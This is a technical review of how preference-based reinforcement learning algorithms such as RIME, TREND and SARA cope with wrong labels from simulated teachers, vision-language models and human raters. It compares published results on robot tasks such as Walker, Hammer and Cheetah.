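| Walker | 500 and 1,000 | 493 | 741 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 and 4,000 | 117 | 301 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Button Press | 10,000 and 20,000 | 38.8 | 80.0 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Hammer | 20,000 and 80,000 | 1.8 | 58.5 | 0.04 | 1.26 |

With the larger budgets, RIME seems to lose about a fifth of its performance on Walker and Button Press and to improve on Hammer. With a constant budget, it loses about half of its performance on Walker and nearly all of it on Hammer. The extra answers helped less at an error rate of 20%, where doubling the number of answers raised RIME's return on Walker from 806 to 894.

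The factor (1 − 2ε)² from the theory of random flips gives a rough idea of how far the extra answers make up for the higher error rate. By that factor, 500 answers at a 10% error rate are worth 320 correct ones, and 1,000 at a 30% error rate are worth only 160. Keeping the value constant would take four times as many answers. Hammer has exactly that increase, with both budgets worth 12,800 correct answers, so a learner that followed the formula would do equally well there at both error rates. RIME roughly did, but PEBBLE fell from 36.6% to 8.6% despite the same increase. RIME's result is therefore an achievement, though it required 60,000 more answers.

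The changing budget doesn't explain RIME's lead over PEBBLE. On Walker, with a constant budget of 500 answers, the area scores were 754 for RIME and 490 for PEBBLE. Under the changing budget, the averages were 838 and 692. The extra answers apparently raised PEBBLE's average more than RIME's. The constant-budget scores come from fewer runs and only three error rates, so the comparison is rough.

Additional answers also stop helping much as the error rate approaches 50%. With 40% of the answers wrong on Walker, ten times as many answers only raised RIME's return from 498 to 555. At 45%, the same increase raised it from 164 to 313, which *RIME* still counts as failure.

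*RIME* lists the need for more feedback at higher error rates as a limitation and describes it as a trade-off between sample efficiency and robustness. Someone who wants to use the algorithm but doesn't know the teacher's error rate cannot tell in advance whether 500 answers will be enough.

### Tuning, checkpoints and averages

An algorithm's settings may suit only correct answers. Park and colleagues tested SURF's confidence threshold, the number of unanswered pairs and the weight of its own labels with an oracle teacher. *RIME* kept the published settings when it tested SURF with flipped answers. It also kept MRN's published settings, but tuned one parameter of RUNE for each task. The settings for the RIME algorithm, by contrast, did well in a test on Walker with 30% of the answers flipped, one of the conditions in the main comparison.

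Some of SURF's collapse could therefore be due to its settings. With noisy answers, a higher confidence threshold or a lower weight on the labels it generates might help, and setting that weight to zero would remove the errors those labels introduce. The paper doesn't test this. However, apart from the speed at which β falls, *RIME* uses the same filter settings on nearly all tasks, and it notes that a different upper threshold would have suited Walker better. Its lead is therefore not only due to tuning for each task.

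A second way to hide fragility is to score each run at its best checkpoint, which favours unstable runs. Nothing suggests that *RIME* did this, and *B-Pref* reports returns at convergence. To see how large the effect could be, suppose an agent's return fluctuates around 900 with a standard deviation of 20 under the oracle, and around 600 with a standard deviation of 150 under a fallible teacher. The best of ten independent evaluations is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 931 under the oracle and 831 under the fallible teacher. Scoring the best checkpoint therefore raises apparent retention from 0.67 to 0.89.

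A real user could not pick that checkpoint, because finding it requires the ground-truth return. The user has only the reward model's predictions, which may keep rising while the true return falls. Choosing settings by the ground-truth return has the same problem. A fairer test would fix the stopping point in advance or select checkpoints with a small set of new answers from the same fallible teacher.

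Averages can also combine runs that succeeded with runs that collapsed, as on Hammer under the oracle. For a success rate with a mean of m percent, the largest possible standard deviation over many runs is √(m · (100 − m)), which occurs when every run scores either 0 or 100. RIME's success rate on Hammer at ε = 0.3 was 58.5% with a standard deviation of 42, close to the maximum of 49. If six runs in ten succeeded 90% of the time and the other four 10% of the time, the mean and spread would be about the same. The exact split is unknown because the paper doesn't report individual scores, but few runs can have been close to 58.5%. Someone who trains a single robot would probably get one that either works well or is nearly useless.

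### What other filters achieve

PEBBLE's weakness against wrong answers is partly due to its standard loss, and researchers in other areas of machine learning have developed several ways to train on unreliable labels. *RIME* added four of them to PEBBLE and tested them with 30% of the answers flipped:

| Method | Treatment of the answers | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
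| PEBBLE | Standard loss | 431 | 165 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| Label smoothing | Replaces 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 | 425 | 117 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| t-CE | Caps the loss on any one answer at about 2.1 | 548 | 234 | 36.0 | 20.2 |
| MAE | Uses the absolute error, which is also capped | 453 | 246 | 71.2 | 17.8 |
| ADT | Drops up to 30% of answers, those with the largest loss | 572 | 295 | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | Keeps, drops or flips by threshold, with a warm start | 741 | 301 | 80.0 | 58.5 |

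(The paper's own comparison lists 125 for PEBBLE on Quadruped, but that is its result with 2,000 answers. The 165 here is its result with 4,000, the number RIME had.)

The capped losses help because a surprising answer no longer dominates the others. When the model is 95% sure of the winner, a wrong answer changes the model about 20 times as much as a correct one under the standard loss, but by the same amount under the absolute error. Label smoothing doesn't remove the imbalance, since a wrong answer still has almost as much effect as before, and it again brought no clear benefit.

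ADT (adaptive denoising training) performs closest to RIME. Its results on Quadruped and Button Press are nearly the same, and it trails on Walker and Hammer by less than two standard errors, even assuming ten runs per method. However, its 30% limit equals the true error rate, which a real user would not know. RIME doesn't need that figure, although it has several settings of its own.

In ADT and RIME, a reward model selects its own training data, so it can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with three reward models that have different starting weights. In every batch, each model selects the 60% of answers on which it has the smallest loss and passes them to the next model in a ring. With 40% of the answers wrong on Hammer, about 80% of the selected answers were correct. Out of every 100 answers, the models kept about 48 of the 60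 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Models that selected data for themselves did worse on the task, though still better than PEBBLE.

The highest success rates in the paper, around 90% with 40% of the answers wrong, also depend on demonstrations. TREND gets one expert demonstration for Button Press, two for opening a drawer and three for Hammer. The agent first learns to imitate them, and afterward they supply between a quarter and half of its training data. On Button Press, exchanging answers between the models raised the success rate from near zero to about 40%, and adding the single demonstration raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE and RIME got the same demonstrations in the main comparison and still did worse, so the exchange of answers also contributes.

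A demonstration is error-free feedback here, but it doesn't count toward the number of comparisons. A score that lists only the comparisons would leave out this help, just as an average over error rates leaves out RIME's larger budgets. At the hardest setting, the share of answers that TREND selects also matches the true share of correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that performance can drop when the selected share is too high or too low, and they advise matching it to the estimated share of correct answers.

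Another experiment tested TREND with answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that judged images of the robot. On the drawer task, 36.4% of its answers were wrong, and TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for an existing method given the same demonstration. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the answers were wrong, and both methods performed poorly because filtering needs most answers to be correct.

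Discarding answers is also questionable when teachers disagree for good reasons. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train several specialised reward models and learn how to weight them for each stretch of behaviour, so that no single model has to average incompatible preferences. They report that this approach predicts preferences better and trains more reliably than strong single models.

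## Does surviving random errors mean surviving systematic ones?

RIME and TREND can withstand a large share of wrong answers when the errors are random, but people's errors probably aren't. Someone comparing clips of a robot, for example, will probably confuse two similar walks more often than a walk and a fall. Such errors are systematic, because their probability depends on what the teacher is comparing. Li, Kethireddy and Das tested RIME against systematic errors in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. RIME usually did worse than it did with the same share of random errors, except on Walker, where it usually did better.

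### Errors that depend on the pair

Li and colleagues describe a teacher by a noise function N(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that the teacher reverses the correct preference between segments τ₁ and τ₂. If the oracle prefers τ₁ with probability T(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the fallible teacher prefers it with probability

T(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) · (1 − N) + T(τ₂ ≻ τ₁) · N

With a constant N of 0.1, this is B-Pref's Mistake teacher. The paper calls constant noise "uniform" and compares it with errors that concentrate on certain pairs:

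| Error type | Pairs on which the teacher errs |
|---|---|
| Distance | Segments with the most similar states and actions |
| VAE | Segments that are most similar after a neural network has compressed them into short codes |
| Magnitude | Segments that differ strongly in one feature, such as the force applied at the joints |
| Margin | Segments for which the reward model predicts nearly equal returns |
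| Hybrid | Pairs that score high on a weighted mix of margin and one of the three criteria above it |
| Adversarial | Pairs on which the reward model gives the wrong answer the highest probability |

For margin errors at a rate of 20%, the program ranks the pairs by predicted gap and reverses the answers for the 20% with the smallest gaps. N is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others. Distance and adversarial errors use a similar cutoff. Margin and adversarial errors depend on the current reward model, so the pairs they affect change during training. Adversarial errors also require the ground-truth reward, so no real teacher would produce them on purpose.

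Magnitude errors follow a smoother formula. If Δ is the difference between the two segments in the average size of the feature, then

N = σ(β · ln(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ))

where σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength, and the program limits the number of flips per batch. This formula conflicts with the paper's assumption that the order of the segments doesn't matter. Swapping them changes the sign of Δ, which turns N into 1 − N.

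### Results in both directions

The main experiments train RIME on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per setting. The budget is 1,000 answers on Walker and Cheetah and 4,000 on Quadruped, whatever the error rate. These are the average final returns at the lowest and highest rates:

| Error type | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
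|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Distance | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| VAE | 884 | 94 | 601 | 212 | 402 | 130 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 568 | 107 |
| Margin | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
| Distance hybrid | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0.04 | 326 | 91 |
| VAE hybrid | 829 | 84 | 569 | 251 | 523 | 120 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 728 | 90 | 522 | 79 | 478 | 58 |
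| Adversarial | 898 | 217 | 565 | 26 | 508 | 79 |

At an error rate of 10%, RIME's return was lower with systematic errors than with uniform flips in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and error type, or 83%. The share was 46% at an error rate of 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. It varied more by task. Over all four rates, systematic errors did more harm in 30 of 32 cases on Cheetah, 24 on Quadruped and 11 on Walker.

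Chance probably doesn't explain the most extreme results. On Cheetah at a 40% error rate, the return was 309 with uniform flips and 0.04 with distance-hybrid errors. The standard deviation for the distance-hybrid runs was 0.08, so all five must have failed. On Walker at the same rate, the return was 360 with distance errors and 120 with uniform flips, a difference of 2.7 standard errors.

The 83% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the 20 drops exceeds two standard errors. All eight comparisons on a task also share the same five runs with uniform flips, so if those runs scored high by chance, all eight could show a drop as a result. For magnitude-hybrid errors, Li and colleagues tried several weights and kept the "optimum" for each task and error rate. If "optimum" means the most harmful weight, this selection exaggerates the damage from this error type.

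Their appendix has clearer evidence from three Meta-world tasks. At an error rate of 10%, all five systematic error types tested led to lower returns than uniform flips. Distance errors lowered the return on Button Press from 3,806 to 3,257, a drop of about six standard errors, and on Hammer from 4,058 to 1,378, a drop of about four. Magnitude errors were the main exception at higher rates. With 40% of answers wrong on Button Press, the return was 2,907 with magnitude errors and 1,238 with uniform flips.

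The Walker results need some caution, because RIME did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in its original ones. With 1,000 answers and 30% random flips, its return was 363, compared with 741 in the paper that introduced it. On Quadruped the returns were close, at 313 and 301. An unusually weak baseline may partly explain why systematic errors looked mild on Walker.

### Why a filter for surprising answers misses them

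RIME's filter keeps an answer if D = −ln P is below a threshold, where P is the probability the reward model gives that answer. On Walker with 30% flips, the threshold settled at 0.97. If the model predicts a gap of 3 between two segments, a wrong answer has a D of about 3.0, and the filter removes it. If the predicted gap is only 0.3, a wrong answer has a D of 0.85 and a correct one 0.55, so the filter keeps both. It keeps every wrong answer on pairs with a predicted gap below about 0.5, which are the pairs where margin errors occur.

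The mistakes can then reinforce themselves, because wrong answers that pass the filter push the reward model towards the reversed order. Once it has learned that order, correct answers to similar questions have the higher D, and the filter may remove them instead. Such filters also rely on most answers being correct, but margin errors at a rate of 40% make every answer wrong among the least certain pairs.

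The results of algorithms without a filter support this explanation. On Cheetah, with 40% of the answers wrong, the final returns were:

| Error type | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Distance | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Distance hybrid | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

RIME performs best under uniform random label flips but collapses under margin and distance-hybrid errors, which PEBBLE and RUNE survive. RIME's filter is the most likely cause, although RIME also differs from PEBBLE in its warm start, and no experiment tests the two separately.

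Li and colleagues report that, across eight types of error including uniform flips, RIME failed to be consistently the best algorithm in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME looks better when judged by their published final returns, where at least one rival beat it in 26 of 32 cases on Cheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). RIME therefore kept an advantage on Quadruped with most types of error, and did worst against its rivals on Cheetah.

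Adversarial errors are the hardest for the filter to catch, because they fall on the pairs where a wrong answer has the lowest D. They severely reduced performance on Cheetah at a 40% error rate and on the Meta-world tasks. On Walker, however, RIME earned more reward with adversarial errors than with uniform flips at every error rate, so a wrong answer that passes the filter doesn't necessarily do much harm.

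### Error rate and error cost

The harm also depends on how much reward is at stake. Suppose a robot has to learn two separate choices. One is between two gaits, worth 10 and 9 points, and the other is between getting up after a fall, worth 10 points, and staying down, worth 0. The teacher answers ten questions about each choice, and the robot follows the majority. Six of the 20 answers are wrong, an error rate of 30%.

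| Where the six errors fall | Gait, correct to wrong | Getting up, correct to wrong | Points lost | Errors weighted by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on each choice | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 | 0 | 30% |
| All on the gaits | 4 to 6 | 10 to 0 | 1 | 5% |
| All on getting up | 10 to 0 | 4 to 6 | 10 | 55% |

At the same error rate, the robot loses 0, 1 or 10 points. The last column is an attempt at a better measure, dividing the total reward gap of the wrongly answered questions by that of all 20 questions, which is 110 points. This measure separates errors about gaits from errors about getting up, but it is higher for the evenly spread errors than for those about gaits, even though the robot loses no points from the evenly spread ones. A teacher's error rate given separately for small, medium and large gaps would be more informative than either single figure.

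The example fits some of the results. Li and colleagues suggest that distance errors are often mild because similar segments tend to earn similar rewards. But a small difference in a robot's position can have a large effect on reward, which may be why distance errors did so much damage on Hammer. Margin errors are riskier for another reason. Early in training, the reward model may predict similar returns for a walk and a fall, so its prediction for a pair can be uncertain even when the true gap in return is large.

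Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how little an error rate guarantees in a related problem, the use of a simulator to choose between robot policies. If the simulator puts a share A of all pairs in the right order, and the user picks the policy it scores highest on each task, the average loss with K policies can be as large as

(1 − A) · K · (K − 1) / 2

as a share of the full range of outcomes. With five policies and 90% of pairs in the right order, this is the whole range, so the figure guarantees nothing. To limit the loss to five percentage points, A must be at least 99.5%. This is a worst case, and typical losses are smaller. A measure based on the sizes of the misjudged gaps gives a tighter guarantee, because it counts errors in the same unit as the loss.

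Some reward errors even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified form of language model training. A wrong reward for an output that the model almost never produces has a negligible effect. Underrating a mediocre but common output can speed up learning, because training may otherwise stall on that output. They also adjusted ranking accuracy to account for these differences between errors. The adjusted measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

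### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, so it can take a person's place in comparing pictures of a robot. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from 2025, on two tasks. In CartPole a cart balances a pole, and in Soccer a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. For each model, they also trained an agent on preference labels flipped uniformly at random, at the same error rate as the model's.

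| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: wrong answers | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| CartPole: return with the model as teacher | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| CartPole: return with uniform flips | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |
| Soccer: wrong answers | 46.3% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Soccer: return with the model as teacher | 5 | 301 | 85 |
| Soccer: return with uniform flips | 67 | 362 | 3 |

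On CartPole, the smallest model gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones, yet the agent still learned the task. When answers were flipped uniformly at random at the same rate, the agent failed completely. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images that were about equally good, such as poles leaning at similar angles to opposite sides. It was accurate enough on the clear cases for the agent to learn from them.

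With the two larger models, uniform flips led to the better result on CartPole, but each result with a larger model comes from a single run, so the reversal may be due to chance. Chance may also explain the paper's observation that the smallest model taught CartPole faster than the larger ones. No agent solved Soccer with any of these teachers, whose mistakes included overlooking a ball already in the goal.

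Errors were also more common on similar pairs in other tests. In *VARP* (2025), a vision-language model judged 68% of pairs correctly when the final images were nearly identical, and 84% when the images also included a sketch of the robot's path. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that accuracy was about 60% with ordinary questions and improved by about 20% when its algorithm chose pairs that were easier to tell apart.

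Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, found that the 16-billion-parameter model Ovis2 tended to choose the second of two images, a bias unrelated to similarity. They showed it 100 images from each of four Meta-world tasks, in every pairing and in both orders. It chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, and its accuracy was between 48% and 59%. If a program shows the images in random order, this bias acts much like random flips, since either image is equally likely to come second.

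Asking each question with the images in both orders would expose a teacher's bias toward one position. On the window-opening task, Ovis2 chose the second image in 9,361 of 10,000 comparisons and was right 54.7% of the time. The published counts imply that it chose the same image in both orders for at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, and that at least 90% of those choices were correct. A user who discarded contradictory answers would lose about seven in eight pairs, but the teacher would be much more accurate on the rest.

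Accuracy also varies by task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded 70% accuracy on every task. The much smaller Phi-3.5-Vision reached 90% on two tasks in the game Minecraft. All the models in these tests are small or at least a year old, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current ones.

### Making use of the pattern

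A systematic error is easier to counter when its pattern is known. On Walker, Li and colleagues used the knowledge that their simulated teacher confused similar segments, and trained RIME only on the least similar pairs. When they also used the error rate, this version consistently did better than ordinary RIME. Without the rate, they kept the least similar half of the pairs, which helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. A real user would first have to find out what kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

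Another approach is to ask easier questions. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a teacher who skips pairs with nearly equal returns. On Hammer, this teacher could answer 63% of the questions that the paper's algorithm chose, but only 13% of those chosen because several reward models disagreed about them.

Müller and Kudenko instead add the learned preferences to the task's own success reward in a form that mathematically cannot change which policy is best, so wrong answers can only affect how fast the agent learns. Their agents did no worse than agents without a teacher, even on two tasks where the teacher, Ovis2, was no better than chance. But the method needs a success reward, which a task learned from preferences alone doesn't have.

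Robot-learning papers from later in 2026 still rely largely on random flips and B-Pref's flaws. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five B-Pref flaws to every question. *PAVE* (2026) flips up to 20% of the labels on a robot's recorded attempts, which lowered its score on one benchmark from 87.0 to 82.7. The paper warns that this result does not guarantee robustness to systematic errors, for instance on the rare occasions when a robot recovers from a mistake.

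Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones, though. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the training ratings hardly affected a language reward model, while random labels gradually lowered its accuracy. A shift that moves all ratings in the same direction can leave most of their order intact. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable automatic graders, attributes a similar conflict between published results to the type of error. The studies that found wrong labels tolerable had flipped labels at random, while the one that found them destructive had used wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes.

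## Do people err the way simulated teachers do?

People err only partly the way simulated teachers do. They make accidental mistakes, call ties and decline to judge, much as B-Pref's simulated teachers do, but they also disagree with the hand-written reward in consistent ways that none of those teachers imitate. Researchers have measured human error rates between 5% and 60%, depending on the task, the people and what counts as an error.

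### A crowd and an oracle teach the same robot

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) taught the two-legged Walker to stand, walk and run, once with answers from people and once with those from an oracle teacher. They used PEBBLE with their improved reward model, which also learns to predict what happens next. About 2,000 people from 46 countries gave some 280,000 answers.

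1. The agent explored for 10,000 steps without any information about the task, so the first clips were the same for all three tasks and both teachers.
2. In each of ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good or answer "cannot tell".
3. The majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded a pair if that answer was "cannot tell", which happened to at most 27 of the 200 pairs in a round.
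4. The reward model learned from 100 of the remaining pairs per round, or 1,000 in total. Ten training runs used different random selections.
5. After the last round, at step 190,000, the agent trained for another 310,000 steps without new answers.

The table gives normalised returns. Its first row comes from a separate test, in which agents trained for 20,000 steps on a reward model fitted to only the first round of answers.

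| | Stand, people | Stand, oracle | Walk, people | Walk, oracle | Run, people | Run, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Until the last round | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People were the better teachers at the start, kept pace until the last round and then fell behind. The reference agent had barely trained at the start, so a value near 1 in the first row doesn't mean that the robot could already run. After the last round, retention was 0.64 on standing and 0.88 on both walking and running. Over all of training, it was 0.92 on walking, close to plain PEBBLE's 0.89 with the Mistake teacher and 0.93 with the Myopic one. It was only 0.73 on standing, so the crowd did far more harm on what should be the easiest task.

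Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. The oracle never called a tie in the first round, while the crowd often did. PEBBLE also usually learned better from the Equal teacher than from the oracle.

The late gap is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can no longer guide the agent once the clips resemble the intended behaviour. If so, their answers should match the oracle's less often toward the end. In the first round, the crowd and the oracle gave the same label to 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Agreement dropped sharply in the second round for standing and running, and less for walking. In the last two rounds, it fell for walking but rose slightly for standing and running, where the human-taught agents still fell behind.

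Another possible cause is that the teachers' answers stopped, which left both reward models in the Walker study fixed from step 190,000. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that agents trained on a frozen reward model sometimes learned to exploit its flaws, raising the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When the teacher kept answering during training, the new answers corrected such flaws. In the Walker study, the reward model trained by people may have had more flaws left to exploit.

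A teacher didn't have to match the oracle closely to produce a similar return, at least early on. In the first-round test, the running task had the lowest match with the oracle and the smallest difference in return between the two teachers. With only three tasks, this pattern could be a coincidence.

### When raters agree with each other but not with the reward

Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement among the raters with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

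κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If raters used all four answers equally often, two of them would agree on 25% of pairs by chance. A kappa of 0.1 would then mean that they agreed on about 33% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.45 on about 59%.

The raters agreed with each other most just before the agents they taught fell behind. Random slips are therefore an unlikely cause, because a vote among 50 people removes most of them. If each rater independently chose the better of two clips 60% of the time, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time. When most raters agree with each other but not with the oracle, they probably share a different view of the task. The rising agreement also counts against the idea that judging became harder, and Metcalf and colleagues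 remark that it suggests the opposite, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip.

Selecting answers by agreement didn't help much either. The researchers trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 random ones:

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
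| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs that raters agreed on least were the worst choice on every task, but for standing and walking, random pairs worked better than the pairs raters agreed on most. Perhaps people agree most on obvious comparisons, from which the reward model learns little. A project that pays several raters per pair and keeps only the unanimous answers could therefore train a worse agent even if its labels contain fewer errors.

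### Error rates from 5% to 60%

| Task | Who answered | Answers that contradict or don't match the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Atari games (Ibarz and colleagues) | Contractors | 5–10% |
| Walker, first round (Metcalf and colleagues) | Majority of 50 people | 25–42%, including ties |
| Hopper backflip (*RIME*) | Five students | Nearly 40% |
| Turning a pen, two datasets (*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*) | Human annotators | 55% and 60% |

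These numbers aren't directly comparable. The oracle in the Walker study never ties in the first round, so each tie by the crowd counts as a mismatch, although a tie does far less harm than a reversed preference.

Only the Atari rate is close to the 10% error rate of B-Pref's Mistake teacher. Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether mistakes at this rate could explain why people taught some games worse than an oracle. They flipped increasing shares of the oracle's answers in all nine games. Error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference to scores in most games, but seriously lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with rare rewards. Their reward model already assumed that a tenth of the answers were random, which probably reduced the effect.

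Slips therefore explain part of the poor human result in Montezuma's Revenge, but not the poor results in Breakout and Pong. In those two games, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the reward models learned that goal. The agent sometimes dropped the ball to collect an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behaviour. People taught better than the oracle only in Beamrider, and each human result comes from a single run.

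The five students in *RIME* had no background in robotics and knew only that a one-legged robot, Hopper, should learn to do backflips. Each answered 100 questions for RIME and 100 for PEBBLE, in shuffled order, without knowing which algorithm had produced a clip. Judging the clips took about five minutes. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward function that experts wrote for the backflip, yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

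This would be very surprising if the errors were random, because 100 answers with 40% random flips are worth about four correct ones by the factor (1 − 2ε)². In the same paper's simulated tests, RIME failed on the running task Cheetah at that error rate, even with 10,000 answers. The students' errors must have been less harmful than random flips. They may have fallen mostly on clips of similar quality, or the students may have had a consistent idea of a good backflip that differed from the experts' formula. The paper doesn't break the errors down, so we can't tell which.

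### How can people be wrong more than half the time?

In the two pen datasets, where a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target position, the labels contradict the reward more than half the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes these labels as exceptionally noisy, but random noise alone cannot push the expected rate above 50%, which is the rate for someone who picks clips by tossing a coin.

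Ties could help explain an error rate as high as 60%, depending on how the researchers counted them. If 30% of the labels were ties and each counted as an error, only 43% of the other labels would have to be wrong to reach that total. Chance may also contribute. Rajaram and colleagues, who used the same pen data, report 100 to 500 pairs in each of their human-labelled datasets. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a measured rate of 55% is compatible with random labelling.

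If neither explains the excess, the annotators must have judged by a standard that conflicts with the reward. They may have judged improvement, for example. The total reward in a short clip depends heavily on where the clip starts, so a clip that begins with the pen near its target can have a high total even if the hand then loses its grip. Someone who judges by progress will prefer a clip in which the pen starts far away and gets closer. Clips that start well have little room for progress, so such a person could be consistent and still contradict the total reward more often than not.

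Labels that are wrong 60% of the time still contain information, because reversing all of them would reduce the error rate to 40%. Adding random flips can also lower their error rate. If an experimenter flips a random 20% of these labels, the error rate falls to 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 56%.

The agents' returns are weak evidence about which explanation is right. With the pen-human labels, two methods in the paper scored above 70 and a third scored 4.5. Agents that learn from fixed recordings can do well even with a wrong reward, because they tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, and these recordings include skilled demonstrations.

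### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Calling an answer an error assumes that people should add up the reward in each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they judge regret instead, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, set out the model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry form but replaces the reward at each step with the optimal advantage:

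A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

V\* is the best return possible from situation s, and Q\* is the best return possible after taking action a there. The advantage is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

The earlier example with two 25-step clips shows the difference. Robot A earns 14 points and then falls, while robot B gets up late and earns 11. If getting up takes at least 14 steps, A loses 11 points within the clip and another 14 while getting up afterward, for a total regret of 25. B has done as well as it could, so its regret is 0. The oracle prefers A, but a person who judges by regret prefers B.

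The Myopic teacher also prefers B, so this pair can't distinguish a short-sighted person from one who judges decisions. Comparing B with a third robot that walks throughout would distinguish them. The third robot earns 25 points with a regret of 0. The Myopic teacher prefers it to B, while someone who judges decisions by their regret considers the two equal. An experimenter who wants to know which fault to simulate could show such pairs to real raters.

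Dandekar and colleagues argue that people compare an action with what they expect this particular agent to manage, rather than with perfect play. Driving close to a cliff saves time if the car never makes a mistake, but someone who has seen the car swerve will prefer the longer road. In their model, the rater's beliefs about the agent's policy replace the optimal policy in the formula above.

They tested this with pairs of driving videos. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same path, but faster in one video and more cautiously in the other. One group of participants first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. After attention checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of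 0.31, which means that if one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the one without a video. The analysis covers only answers in which participants had extreme confidence.

People who agree on the goal can therefore label the same clips differently if they have seen the agent do different things. In a simulated grid world with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues found that a teacher's wrong beliefs about the agent usually lowered its return. When the agent moved at random half the time, its return was −7.4 with a teacher who expected this and −8.5 with a teacher who expected perfect play. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, the teacher who expected perfect play did better than the one with accurate beliefs.

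People might also ask too much of an agent. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) worry in *MENTOR* that people who choose intermediate goals for a robot will favour ones that are close to the final goal but that the robot can't reach yet. Their method limits how far away the next goal may be.

### Human labels with extra flips

Another way to study realistic errors is to start with human labels and flip some at random. Rajaram and colleagues did this to test SARA, which avoids relying on individual comparisons. SARA puts all preferred clips in one group and all rejected clips in another, then trains a network to tell the groups apart. It rewards new behaviour according to its similarity to the preferred group as a whole, so a few mislabelled clips have little influence.

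The next table averages the published scores over six tasks with recorded behaviour. An agent trained on the true reward averages 76.2.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer with ADT | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |

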